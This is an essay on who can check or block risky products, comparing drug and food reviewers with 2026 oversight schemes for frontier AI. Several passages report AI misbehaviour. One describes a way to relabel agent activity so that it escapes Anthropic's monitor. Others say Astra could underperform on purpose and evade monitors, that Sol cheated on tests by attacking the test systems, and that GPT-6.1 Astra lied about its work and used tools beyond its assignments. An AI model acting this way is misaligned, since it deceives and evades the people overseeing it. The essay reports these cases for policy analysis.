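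GAO also set up a fake board, with a mailbox for an address and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!". A real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery. The Department of Health and Human Services registered the fake board online, then accepted it as the reviewer for GAO's fake device company, which could have used that approval to apply for federal research money. *HHS also faulted in GAO investigation* reports that the head of the department's research protection office replied that a fictitious company would probably fail at the later stages of a competitive grant process. That may be true, but privately funded research would not go through those stages.

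Three boards are far too few to give a failure rate, but the test does show why letting sponsors choose their reviewers is dangerous even when most reviewers are careful. If each board independently refuses a bad study two times in three, a sponsor that tries one board has a 33 percent chance of approval. Trying three raises the chance of at least one approval to 70 percent, because the chance that all three refuse is 8 in 27.

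Boards have also failed after a trial began. In a Texas trial of an antipsychotic drug in 2002, a 47-year-old man died after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhea and other symptoms. Kutz told Congress that the board had not made sure participants knew the risks at the outset. Another board let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining the fraud reports it had received.

For a drug, the FDA reviews the IND in addition to the ethics board's review, so a sponsor that looks for a lenient board can still face a hold. GAO's device also resembled those that need the FDA's approval before testing, and GAO's investigators avoided that check by lying.

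### Data monitoring committees

In most large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is in the comparison group. The sponsor's staff should not know either, because they might change the trial to suit the results. Somebody still has to notice if patients on the drug are dying faster, so a small data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and at least one statistician, meets privately during the trial to compare the unblinded results of the two groups.

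A trial's sponsor normally chooses the members of its data monitoring committee, pays them and agrees a charter with them. FDA rules require such a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, though the agency recommends one for many large trials. The committee can recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, but the sponsor makes the final decision.

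The committee's statistician decides in advance how strong the results must be to stop the trial early, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false positive. If researchers test a useless drug's results five times during a trial at the usual 5 percent significance level, the chance that it looks effective at least once is about 14 percent. The committee therefore requires much stronger evidence early on. Under one common rule with a single check halfway through, the result must be strong enough that chance alone would produce it only about 5 times in 1,000. Committees usually need less evidence to act when the results suggest harm.

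Pfizer's cholesterol drug torcetrapib shows the system working. In December 2006, the committee monitoring a trial of about 15,000 patients found 82 deaths among those taking torcetrapib and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended stopping the trial, and within days Pfizer did so and abandoned the drug. Pfizer could legally have refused, but it would have had to defend that choice to the FDA, the ethics boards and eventually patients' lawyers.

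Outside reviewers can have financial ties to the company whose product they review. The committee monitoring a trial of Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which ended in 2000, saw more heart problems among patients taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, and it let the trial continue. Shortly before the trial ended, the committee's chairman received a consulting contract from Merck, and he disclosed that his family owned about $70,000 of the company's shares. His interests may not have affected the decision, since some researchers thought the older drug was protecting the heart. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after the committee for a different trial advised stopping that trial.

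These committees seldom speak in public, but one committee's concern became public in March 2021. AstraZeneca had announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective in an American trial. The monitoring board, which the National Institutes of Health had helped set up to oversee several vaccine trials, told the company and federal officials that the figure might be based on outdated data. The officials could publish the concern because the board reported to them as well as to the company, and they did so within a day. AstraZeneca soon revised the figure to 76 percent.

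### Australia's notification scheme

Australia relies more heavily on ethics committees. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, which covers most trials, a sponsor sends its protocol and a summary of the animal data to a human research ethics committee. The committee has at least eight members, including lay people and a lawyer, and considers the science as well as the ethics. It may hire a toxicologist as an adviser. Once the committee and the hospital or clinic have agreed, the sponsor notifies the national regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), and pays a small fee. The TGA does not evaluate the data before the trial begins.

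The maker of G-17 could therefore give the pill to Australian volunteers without waiting 30 days for a government reviewer. Nobody at the TGA would have asked why the company wanted to dose people for four weeks after dosing rats for two. The committee might have asked, but it would have relied largely on the company's summary, whereas the FDA receives full tables from the main animal studies.

The company or its investigators choose which committee to apply to. Some committees belong to hospitals, and others are private and charge a fee. The company cannot start a trial without a committee's approval, but it may revise a rejected study and apply to another committee. The TGA can still stop a trial, inspect records and demand information. A few high-risk products, including some gene-modified cell therapies, must go through a separate scheme in which the TGA reviews the data first.

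Two early drug trials in Europe ended in disaster after regulators had reviewed the plans, and Australia has had no widely known disaster on that scale. In London in 2006, six healthy men suffered organ failure after doctors gave them an experimental antibody within minutes of one another. In Rennes, France, in 2016, one volunteer died and others suffered brain injuries. Both cases show that regulators can miss a dangerous flaw in a trial plan. But disasters are too rare to show whether Australian committees do better or worse than regulators, and an agency that does not review trials in advance also learns less about near misses.

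American ethics boards, monitoring committees and Australian ethics committees all work under a government agency that can stop a trial. Their record is therefore evidence about reviewers backed by a regulator, which the American AI schemes of 2026 mostly lack.

### The June executive order and government testing

The US government began testing some models before release without a statute. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their new models before release, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Officials had renegotiated arrangements from the Biden administration.

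President Trump then postponed a broader order before signing it on June 2. The final version shortened the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). It left out the drug-style approval that Hassett had described. The text explicitly rules out a mandatory license or clearance before release, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

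The full text, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a procedure with several steps:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
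4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order provides for government testers to use the model itself, which is more access than an Australian ethics committee gets. But a developer can decline at any step and can proceed after 30 days whatever the testers find. The testers work under confidentiality rules and cannot freely publish their results. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes its classification has no formal appeal like those the FDA provides.

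The procedure might not cover R-9 at all, because the order bases the classification on cybersecurity and R-9's dangerous skill is in biology. The detailed framework that the administration presented to companies in August may cover R-9, since it reportedly applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. But the administration did not publish the framework, and according to a person familiar with the briefing, officials had not clearly defined either "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

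Nolan also found that the framework appeared to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese models that most worry Washington. Companies would reportedly submit models close to launch, after most internal use had begun. During the review, the model would stay in a secure environment where the company's own employees had limited access. If companies followed that rule, it would restrict internal deployment more tightly than most of their own frameworks do, at least for those weeks.

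The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the scheme voluntary in form but sees significant new machinery in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The government's other powers give that charge some weight. In June it used export controls against Anthropic, and OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing the model Sol. A company that knows this may feel obliged to follow advice from government testers.

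Axios' *AI+ Government* noted that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian office that already evaluated models, had no role in the June order. Representative Trahan objected that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly complained that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Some secrecy is reasonable because a published test of hacking ability could help hackers, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the testing is strict.

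### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Microsoft, which had agreed to government testing in May, was not among the six signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that a company should have:

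- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons, and that keep models from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the faults they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
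- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

The design resembles corporate financial auditing, in which an outside firm examines the accounts and reports to a committee of the board. But the law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and a regulator oversees the auditors, whereas the AI accord creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

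The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance, a weaker commitment quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

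Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, pointed out that the deadlines cover hiring the auditors but not finishing the audits. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on December 31, release R-9 in January and receive the auditor's first report in the summer. The four layers do not specify which records the auditor must see or require that its findings be published. The company chooses and pays the auditor and can replace it. If the auditor concluded that R-9's safeguards were inadequate, it could tell the board committee, which could press the executives or ask the whole board to act. The accord does not require the company to stop in the meantime.

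That is still better than a system in which only the executives hear bad news. A written warning from an outside auditor gives directors a reason to ask questions and may become evidence in a lawsuit if they do nothing. The effect will depend on the directors, who also answer to shareholders.

### An industry-funded regulator on the FINRA model

Some of the same companies have supported a stronger arrangement, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private nonprofit that polices American brokerage firms. The firms must join it to do business with the public, and their fees fund it. It writes rules, inspects members, fines them and can expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and can review its decisions.

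In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body for frontier AI. Independent technical experts would run it under federal oversight, and the industry would pay for its staff and computing power. It would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, companies would have to take part to deploy a model in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

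Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a comparable plan for an independent body that would report to the SEC, and the White House was reviewing it that month. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that companies wanted more predictable treatment after the government's interventions in June. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised Hassabis's version. The September accord is looser, with each company hiring its own auditor.

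Hassabis's plan comes closer to a veto than the other plans for reviewers outside government. If a company must take part to deploy a model, the reviewing body could delay R-9 by declaring the company's submission incomplete. Nobody has written the rules that would determine whether the body could refuse a model that had completed the tests and failed them. If it could, it would differ from an FDA mainly in who employs the reviewers and who pays them.

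It matters who pays the reviewers. The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding to the way companies paid the credit-rating agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in ratings in the 2008 financial crisis. A sole regulator would avoid part of that problem, because a company that disliked its verdict could not hire a rival, but companies could still influence its budget and board. FINRA requires more public members than industry members on its board, although critics worry that the public members can acquire interests in the industry over time.

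The Council's article also expresses doubt that such a body would get enough access to models. Companies now decide whether to give outside testers access, one release at a time and under nondisclosure agreements. The article recommends using AI companies' money for shared testing equipment but not for defining what counts as safe. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies, a problem that FINRA's inspectors do not have.

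FINRA's record is mixed. In 2009 a committee appointed by its board found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the frauds of Allen Stanford and Bernard Madoff, despite warnings about Stanford. A private body's power to shut down a company also raises constitutional questions. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC reviewed the decision. An AI body with power over releases might therefore need a government agency to confirm its refusals, which would bring back part of the government veto the design was meant to avoid.

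### Compliance reviews

In a narrower kind of review, an independent party checks whether a developer follows its own published safety framework, as Aidan Homewood and colleagues proposed in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic's yearly outside check is a voluntary example. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party for an independent compliance audit every year.

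A compliance reviewer for R-9 would check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, wrote the reports and got the right people to sign them. This kind of review is fairly easy to do and leaves little room for political judgment, so it appeals to people who fear a licensing office. But it has the same limit as California's SB 53, since the company writes the rules and can change them.

### Assessors inside the companies

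A more demanding proposal would put the reviewers in the developer's offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluators with access much like that of an employee doing similar safety work. They would see the systems that monitor AI agents, read incident records, question staff and attend relevant meetings. Most outside testers have only sent questions to a nearly finished model through an online connection, so they have learned little about how the company uses it internally.

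METR, the nonprofit that proposed safety frameworks, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and changing one setting could relabel an agent's activity so that it escaped monitoring. The assessor also found that the system was not checking calls to subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a task. Anthropic fixed that fault in less than 24 hours. Some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

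In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, worked inside OpenAI to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to stay two days but stayed six. They could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to often unreliable AI agents. OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms, so it could have withheld damaging findings from the public.

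Charnock and colleagues recommend firmer terms. Assessors would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable, and the assessors would say whether a deletion affected their conclusions. They would avoid significant commercial ties to the company and payment that depended on their findings. A named senior employee would have to answer their recommendations, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. In later versions of the scheme, the assessors could take the worst cases to a government agency.

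The companies have accepted some of this. Amodei committed Anthropic to an embedded team with continuing access, desks and company laptops, and to limits on redaction like those described above. Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI, where outside assessors have worked on site since November. METR has reviewed Anthropic's written case that its models pose little risk of catastrophic misbehavior.

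None of these arrangements lets an assessor block a model's release. If embedded assessors found in R-9's training records that it had learned to hide its abilities during tests, they would tell the senior safety employee, then the board, and then readers of their next report. The company could still release R-9 at any point. Supporters expect few companies to do so when a damning report is about to appear. That is plausible if customers, investors and staff read such reports and care about them. It is less convincing when a rival is about to release a similar model, because delay would then hurt the company immediately, while the damage to its reputation is uncertain.

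The same paper compares embedded assessors with the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, large banks and slaughterhouses. But American law bars meat plants from slaughtering animals for food unless a federal inspector is present, so a plant that sends its inspector away must stop work. An AI company that ends its agreement with an assessor can carry on as before.

A voluntary scheme has trouble closing that gap. Continuous access, unannounced visits, detailed publication and reports to the government would make an assessor more effective, but Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that several of them would also make developers less willing to take part. One concession they discuss is an exit clause that would let the developer block publication of everything except the visit's purpose and dates. A company that expected bad findings would have the strongest reason to insist on such a clause.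 A law could require developers to accept independent assessors on fixed terms and still leave the release decision with the company. Illinois has taken that approach for compliance audits, but no American law yet requires a company to host assessors with the access Charnock and colleagues describe.

| Reviewer | Who chooses and pays | Can it stop the work? | Does it see raw evidence? | May it publish? | Can the company drop it? |
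|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ethics board | The institution or sponsor; independent boards charge fees | Yes, the trial it reviews | Partly; it relies mainly on the plan and reports | It reports serious problems to the FDA, not to the public | The sponsor can take a refused study to another board |
| Data monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | No, it advises | Yes, including unblinded results | Rarely | The sponsor appoints the members and can replace them |
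| Australian ethics committee | The sponsor or hospital; private committees charge fees | Yes, the trial it reviews | Mostly summaries of animal data | Not normally | The sponsor can apply to another committee |
| Government testers under the June order | The government | No | They can test the model for up to 30 days | Not freely; confidentiality rules apply | The company need not submit a model |
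| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | No | The accord sets no minimum | The accord creates no duty to publish | Yes |
| FINRA-style body, as Hassabis proposes | Independent experts run it and the industry pays | Not at first; later it might block American deployment | It would test models; further access is unsettled | Unsettled | Not once participation is compulsory |
| Embedded assessors, as Charnock and colleagues propose | The company and the assessor agree terms; no significant commercial ties | No, but they can go to the board | Yes, much as internal safety staff do | Yes, at least quarterly, with limited redactions | Yes, while the scheme is voluntary |

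## Will a company refuse its own product?

Releasing a harmful product also hurts the company, so even a selfish company will sometimes refuse to release one. How often it refuses depends on how much of the harm falls on the company and how much it would lose by waiting.

Suppose that a successful release of R-9 would earn its developer 100 and bring its users benefits worth another 100. If the release is harmful, neither gain occurs, the company loses 50 in damages and lost customers, and other people lose 1,000. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter. The chance of harm is *p*.

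- The company expects 100(1 − *p*) − 50*p*, or 100 − 150*p*. It gains by releasing when *p* is below 67 percent.
- The public as a whole, including the company, expects 200(1 − *p*) − 1,050*p*, or 200 − 1,250*p*. Release is worthwhile when *p* is below 16 percent.
- An official takes the blame for the whole loss of 1,050 but gets credit for only 20 of the 200 in benefits. That official expects 20 − 1,070*p* and approves only when *p* is below about 2 percent.

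| Chance of harm | Company | Public as a whole | Official |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +85, so it releases | +75, so release is right | −87, so the official refuses |
| 30% | +55, so it releases | −175, so release is wrong | −301, so the official refuses |

The company is right to release the model when the risk is 10 percent, and the official's refusal costs the public 75. At 30 percent the official is right to refuse, and the company's release costs the public 175. If every model carried one of these two risks, leaving the choice to the company would serve the public better only if more than 70 percent of models carried the lower one.

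Liability and competition could change these numbers in ways that matter for AI. Courts could make the company as careful as the public would like by charging it 525 for a harmful release. That is half of the total loss, matching the company's half of the total benefit. Without that charge, if holding R-9 back would lose the company 60 in sales to a competitor, it does better by releasing at any level of risk. Even if harm were certain, it would lose 50 by releasing and 60 by waiting.

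The example assumes executives care only about the company's money. Many also care about strangers, and they act as though the company's own loss were larger than 50. Outsiders can infer how much larger only from what companies do.

### Who pays to find out

The example also assumes the chance of harm is known, but somebody has to pay to estimate it. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) built a mathematical model of that step in *Research and the Approval Process* and applied it to drug regulation.

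In their model, a company pays for research and gains the same amount from approval whether its product is good or bad. An evaluator, who might be a doctor acting for patients or a government agency, gains if a good product is approved and loses if a bad one is. Both sides see the results as they come in. For each product, the company keeps testing until the evidence meets the approval standard or reaches a giving-up point, where it is so bad that more testing isn't worth the money.

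The economists compare three ways of dividing control, which they match to periods in American drug law:

1. **Developer authority.** The company decides when to stop testing and asks for approval once, and the evaluator must answer yes or no on the evidence so far. This resembles the early 1900s, when the American Medical Association screened drugs but could not demand more research.
2. **Open-ended demands.** The evaluator can keep sending the company back for more evidence, roughly as the FDA could after 1938.
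3. **A standard fixed in advance.** The evaluator announces how strong the evidence must be before research starts, roughly as the FDA has done since 1962.

Suppose first that testing is free and instant. An evaluator who weighs the users' gain of 100 against other people's loss of 1,000 will accept a product once it is at least 91 percent likely to be safe. Out of 100 products, 50 are safe and 50 harmful, and at the start nobody knows which. A company with developer authority stops testing a product as soon as confidence in its safety reaches 91 percent. It wins approval for 55 products, the 50 safe ones and 5 harmful ones. An evaluator who could fix the standard in advance would require complete evidence and accept only the 50 safe ones.

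Because real tests cost money, a strict standard can stop a company from testing a good drug. If a trial costs 30, approval is worth 100 and the drug has a 40 percent chance of passing, the company expects to gain 10 and runs the trial. If a stricter standard cuts that chance to 25 percent, the company expects to lose 5 and drops the drug, so nobody learns whether it was good.

Henry and Ottaviani show that whenever research costs anything, the company gives up too early under all three arrangements. The problem is smallest under developer authority and largest under open-ended demands. The evaluator tends to ask for too much evidence because it pays nothing for the research and does not count the company's profit. Once research is expensive enough, or delay costly enough, developer authority produces the greatest total benefit, even though it lets through the most bad products. A high product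 price also favors developer authority. In their model, however much research costs, both the company and the evaluator do better when the standard is fixed in advance than when the evaluator never says how much evidence is enough.

Advocates of leaving decisions to AI developers could use part of this result. Testing an AI model costs much less than running clinical trials, but delay is expensive for a product that stays current for about a year. However, even when the developer has authority in the formal model, the evaluator can still reject the product, whereas today's frontier developers need no one's approval. The evaluator in the formal model also bears the harm of a bad approval, while R-9's customers would bear little of it. The formal model also assumes that the company cannot hide or falsify results, which rules out cases like MER/29. The result therefore supports letting a developer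 run its own tests and choose when to apply, but gives much less support to letting it approve its own product.

### The drugs that companies drop

Drug makers abandon most of their own drugs. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, tracked thousands of development programs between 2011 and 2020 and published the share that advanced from each stage.

| Step | Share that moved on | Left from 1,000 that began phase 1 |
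|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 to phase 2 | 52.0% | 520 |
| Phase 2 to phase 3 | 28.9% | 150 |
| Phase 3 to application | 57.8% | 87 |
| Application to approval | 90.6% | 79 |

Of the 921 programs that failed, 913 ended before the company asked for permission to sell. The FDA turned down about 8. This is a lower rejection rate than Sacks found, with half of new active ingredients approved on the first submission, because the count here leaves out drugs that were eventually approved and the data include new uses of drugs already on sale.

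Formal refusals at the start of testing account for few of the 913. According to a count cited by Henry and Ottaviani, the FDA put 8.9 percent of 1,410 trial applications on hold in 2013 and later cleared about half of the held applications.

Companies usually stop because the drug does not work. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2016) followed 640 new drugs that had reached late-stage trials and found that 344 had failed. Weak effect was the main reason for 57 percent of the failures, commercial considerations for 22 percent and safety for 17 percent.

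Companies would probably have made the commercial decisions without the FDA, and some of the safety ones too, since a company that sells a dangerous drug can expect lawsuits. They would have been less likely to drop drugs for not working, which is the largest group of decisions. Before the 1962 law required proof that a drug worked, companies sold hundreds of products without good evidence, and in many cases they had never run the trials that would have exposed the ineffective ones. A modern company whose phase 3 trial fails knows that the FDA will see the results, so by stopping it saves the cost of a hopeless application.

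Almost any company would have dropped torcetrapib once it saw the death counts, as Pfizer did. But the counts came from a trial of about 15,000 patients, and few companies would pay for such a trial if the FDA let them sell the drug without it. Doctors and insurers would still ask for some evidence, so companies would still do some research. The record shows that companies often refuse their own products when someone else will check the evidence next, but it can't show how often they would refuse without that check.

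### Food additives that companies approve themselves

Food law comes closer to showing whether a company will refuse its own product. In 1958 Congress required the FDA's approval for new food additives but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). The exemption covers familiar ingredients such as vinegar, but also new ones, and a company may decide that its own ingredient qualifies without telling the FDA. If it chooses to send the agency its reasoning and the staff raise concerns, it may ask them to stop their review. Withdrawing the notice does not by itself bar the company from selling the ingredient.

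Thomas Neltner and colleagues (2013), in *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe*, examined who had made the safety judgment in all 451 notices that companies sent between 1997 and 2012:

- an employee of the manufacturer made it in 22.4 percent of cases;
- an employee of a consulting firm that the manufacturer had chosen made it in 13.3 percent;
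- a panel of experts chosen by the manufacturer or its consulting firm made it in 64.3 percent.

No standing panel chosen by a third party made any of them. One expert sat on 128 of the 290 panels, and 225 of the panels included at least one of the ten busiest experts.

The study counts conflicts of interest and does not measure harm, so it doesn't show how many of the judgments were wrong. It also covers only companies that chose to notify the FDA, which were presumably more confident in their evidence than those that did not. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, reported in 2014 that 56 companies appeared to be marketing 275 chemicals based on safety judgments they had not sent to the agency.

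In 2022 the meal company Daily Harvest sold a lentil dish containing tara flour, a protein-rich powder from a South American tree. The FDA had not reviewed the flour before it reached the market. Nearly 400 people reported falling ill, and more than 130 went to the hospital, some with liver damage. Two years later the FDA concluded that tara flour was not generally recognized as safe.

In March 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA to explore ending companies' freedom to judge the safety of their own ingredients in secret. The agency then added to its agenda a proposed rule that would require companies to notify it of these judgments. As the FDA described the rule, officials would see every judgment, but the company and the experts it hires would still judge each ingredient first.

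Food makers have reasons to be careful, since poisoned customers sue and stop buying. The people at risk are their own customers, which is not true of the worst dangers from AI. Yet in several decades the system has not produced independent reviewers on its own, because the law never gave companies a reason to hire any.

### GPT-6 Astra: a Critical model goes on sale

OpenAI has faced this choice publicly twice. On August 7, 2026, the company first announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described Astra's slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over hacking ability. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release the model.

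The evidence for the rating was strong. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), staff asked Astra to attack a widely used, well-protected browser, and they could supervise it but not give it ideas. In 29 hours it found previously unknown flaws and took control of a version that turned out to lack some of the normal protections. It needed 12 more hours to break the official release. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

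OpenAI released the model on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. It met some of its 2025 framework's conditions for a Critical model more fully than others.

| What the 2025 framework set out | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, then continued smaller work under stricter controls; held its largest run until August 28 |
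| Update the framework before any model reaches Critical (stated as an expectation) | Announced on August 18 that it would change the framework; rated Astra under the old text on September 1 |
| Put safeguards in place that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, both in development and before release | The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the leadership judged the safeguards sufficient |

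Whether OpenAI followed its halting rule depends on how strictly the rule is read. "Halt further development" sounds like a complete stop, and work on Astra never stopped completely. But the framework applies the halt to a model that has reached Critical, and until September 1 OpenAI had said only that Astra might have. OpenAI restarted its largest training run four days before it announced the rating, and by the time of the announcement it could say that it had already specified the safeguards. The company therefore controlled both when its rule took effect and what standard would satisfy it.

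*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critic's post about the 2025 revision, had pointed out the year before that OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would require at the Critical level. A company that commits to stop until it has written a standard is bound only until it writes one.

OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the pause still brought great cost and delay to its research. It had stopped its most advanced models from running code in research clusters, then cleared each kind of work separately. In mid-August, many Astra training and testing jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

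OpenAI also had evidence that the new safeguards helped. Testers gave models extremely hard hacking exercises that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. OpenAI reported on September 1 that the earlier model Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56 percent of those tests, while Astra tried in none. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for Sol, and OpenAI used separate classifiers as a further safeguard.

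Other findings were less reassuring. Developers watch for trouble partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on a test without being caught, and it sometimes got through sabotage exercises undetected. OpenAI disclosed all this on the day of release. Six days later it amended the system card to stress that a lack of failures in its tests did not prove the model reliable in every setting.

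A careful official might have approved Astra on the same evidence. OpenAI attached no number to the phrase "sufficiently minimize", so nobody outside the company can tell whether it accepted a risk of one in a thousand or one in ten. Outside testers examined the model before its release, but none of them could block it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a refusal

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It confirmed the decision on September 28, hours after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

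Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. The model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, and it was more deceptive, hiding what it had or had not done on a task. It also used outside tools and went beyond its assignments without asking permission. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on work done without human help, and might have announced the model at its developer conference the next day.

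This is good evidence that a frontier developer will refuse a finished product. No law required the cancellation, and OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away. The incentive example also suggests why this refusal was easier than holding back GPT-6 Astra would have been. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so the new version would have added only part of a model's usual revenue. If that extra revenue were 20 instead of 100, and a harmful release still lost the company 50, it would stop at a 29 percent chance of harm instead of 67 percent. The faults would also have hurt paying customers, who will complain or leave if an agent lies about the work it has done. If that raised the company's loss from 50 to 200, it would stop at 9 percent.

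OpenAI would get no such market signal about R-9's skill with pathogens, because most customers would never notice it and the model would do their work just as well.

The public learned of this refusal because a newspaper found out. Companies may drop other models quietly, as drug makers do, so the known cases may understate how often they refuse. They may also have released models over internal objections that never became public. The known decisions are too few to estimate how often either happens.

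### Claude Mythos Preview: a limited release

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose skill at finding software flaws alarmed banks and governments. It did not offer the model to the public, but gave access to selected companies and organizations, including large software makers, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

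Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, so its rules did not require the restriction. The company imposed it anyway, at some cost in sales.

Suppose a general release had a 30 percent chance of causing harm, and limited access cut that to 5 percent while earning the company 40 and its vetted users 50. The public as a whole would expect to gain 33 from limited access and lose 175 from a general release. The company would expect to gain about 36 from limited access and 55 from a general release, so a purely selfish company would sell to everyone. Anthropic's choice to limit access suggests that its leaders gave weight to other people's losses, or expected the company to lose much more than the 50 assumed here in a disaster. The model was also reportedly expensive to run, so the company gave up less by keeping the launch small.

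Limited access works as long as the company can choose its customers and no rival sells an equivalent model to everyone. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly in September, it too limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

### How the promises changed

A company loses nothing by promising to stop while its models are far from the danger level. It has the most reason to rewrite the promise when a model reaches that level, because it would then have to stop.

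OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if the risk was "high" or lower. The April 2025 version dropped those limits. OpenAI may now release a model with High or Critical abilities if it finds that safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It described the change as streamlining the levels into two clear thresholds. GPT-6 Astra is a Critical model, so under the 2023 framework OpenAI could have released it only by concluding that safeguards had lowered its risk two levels, to medium.

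Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers, explaining in the change log that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm.

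The same version promised that if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards because of a less careful competitor, it would remain more protective than that competitor. A company that follows this rule can still loosen its protections whenever the least careful developer does, as long as its own remain stronger.

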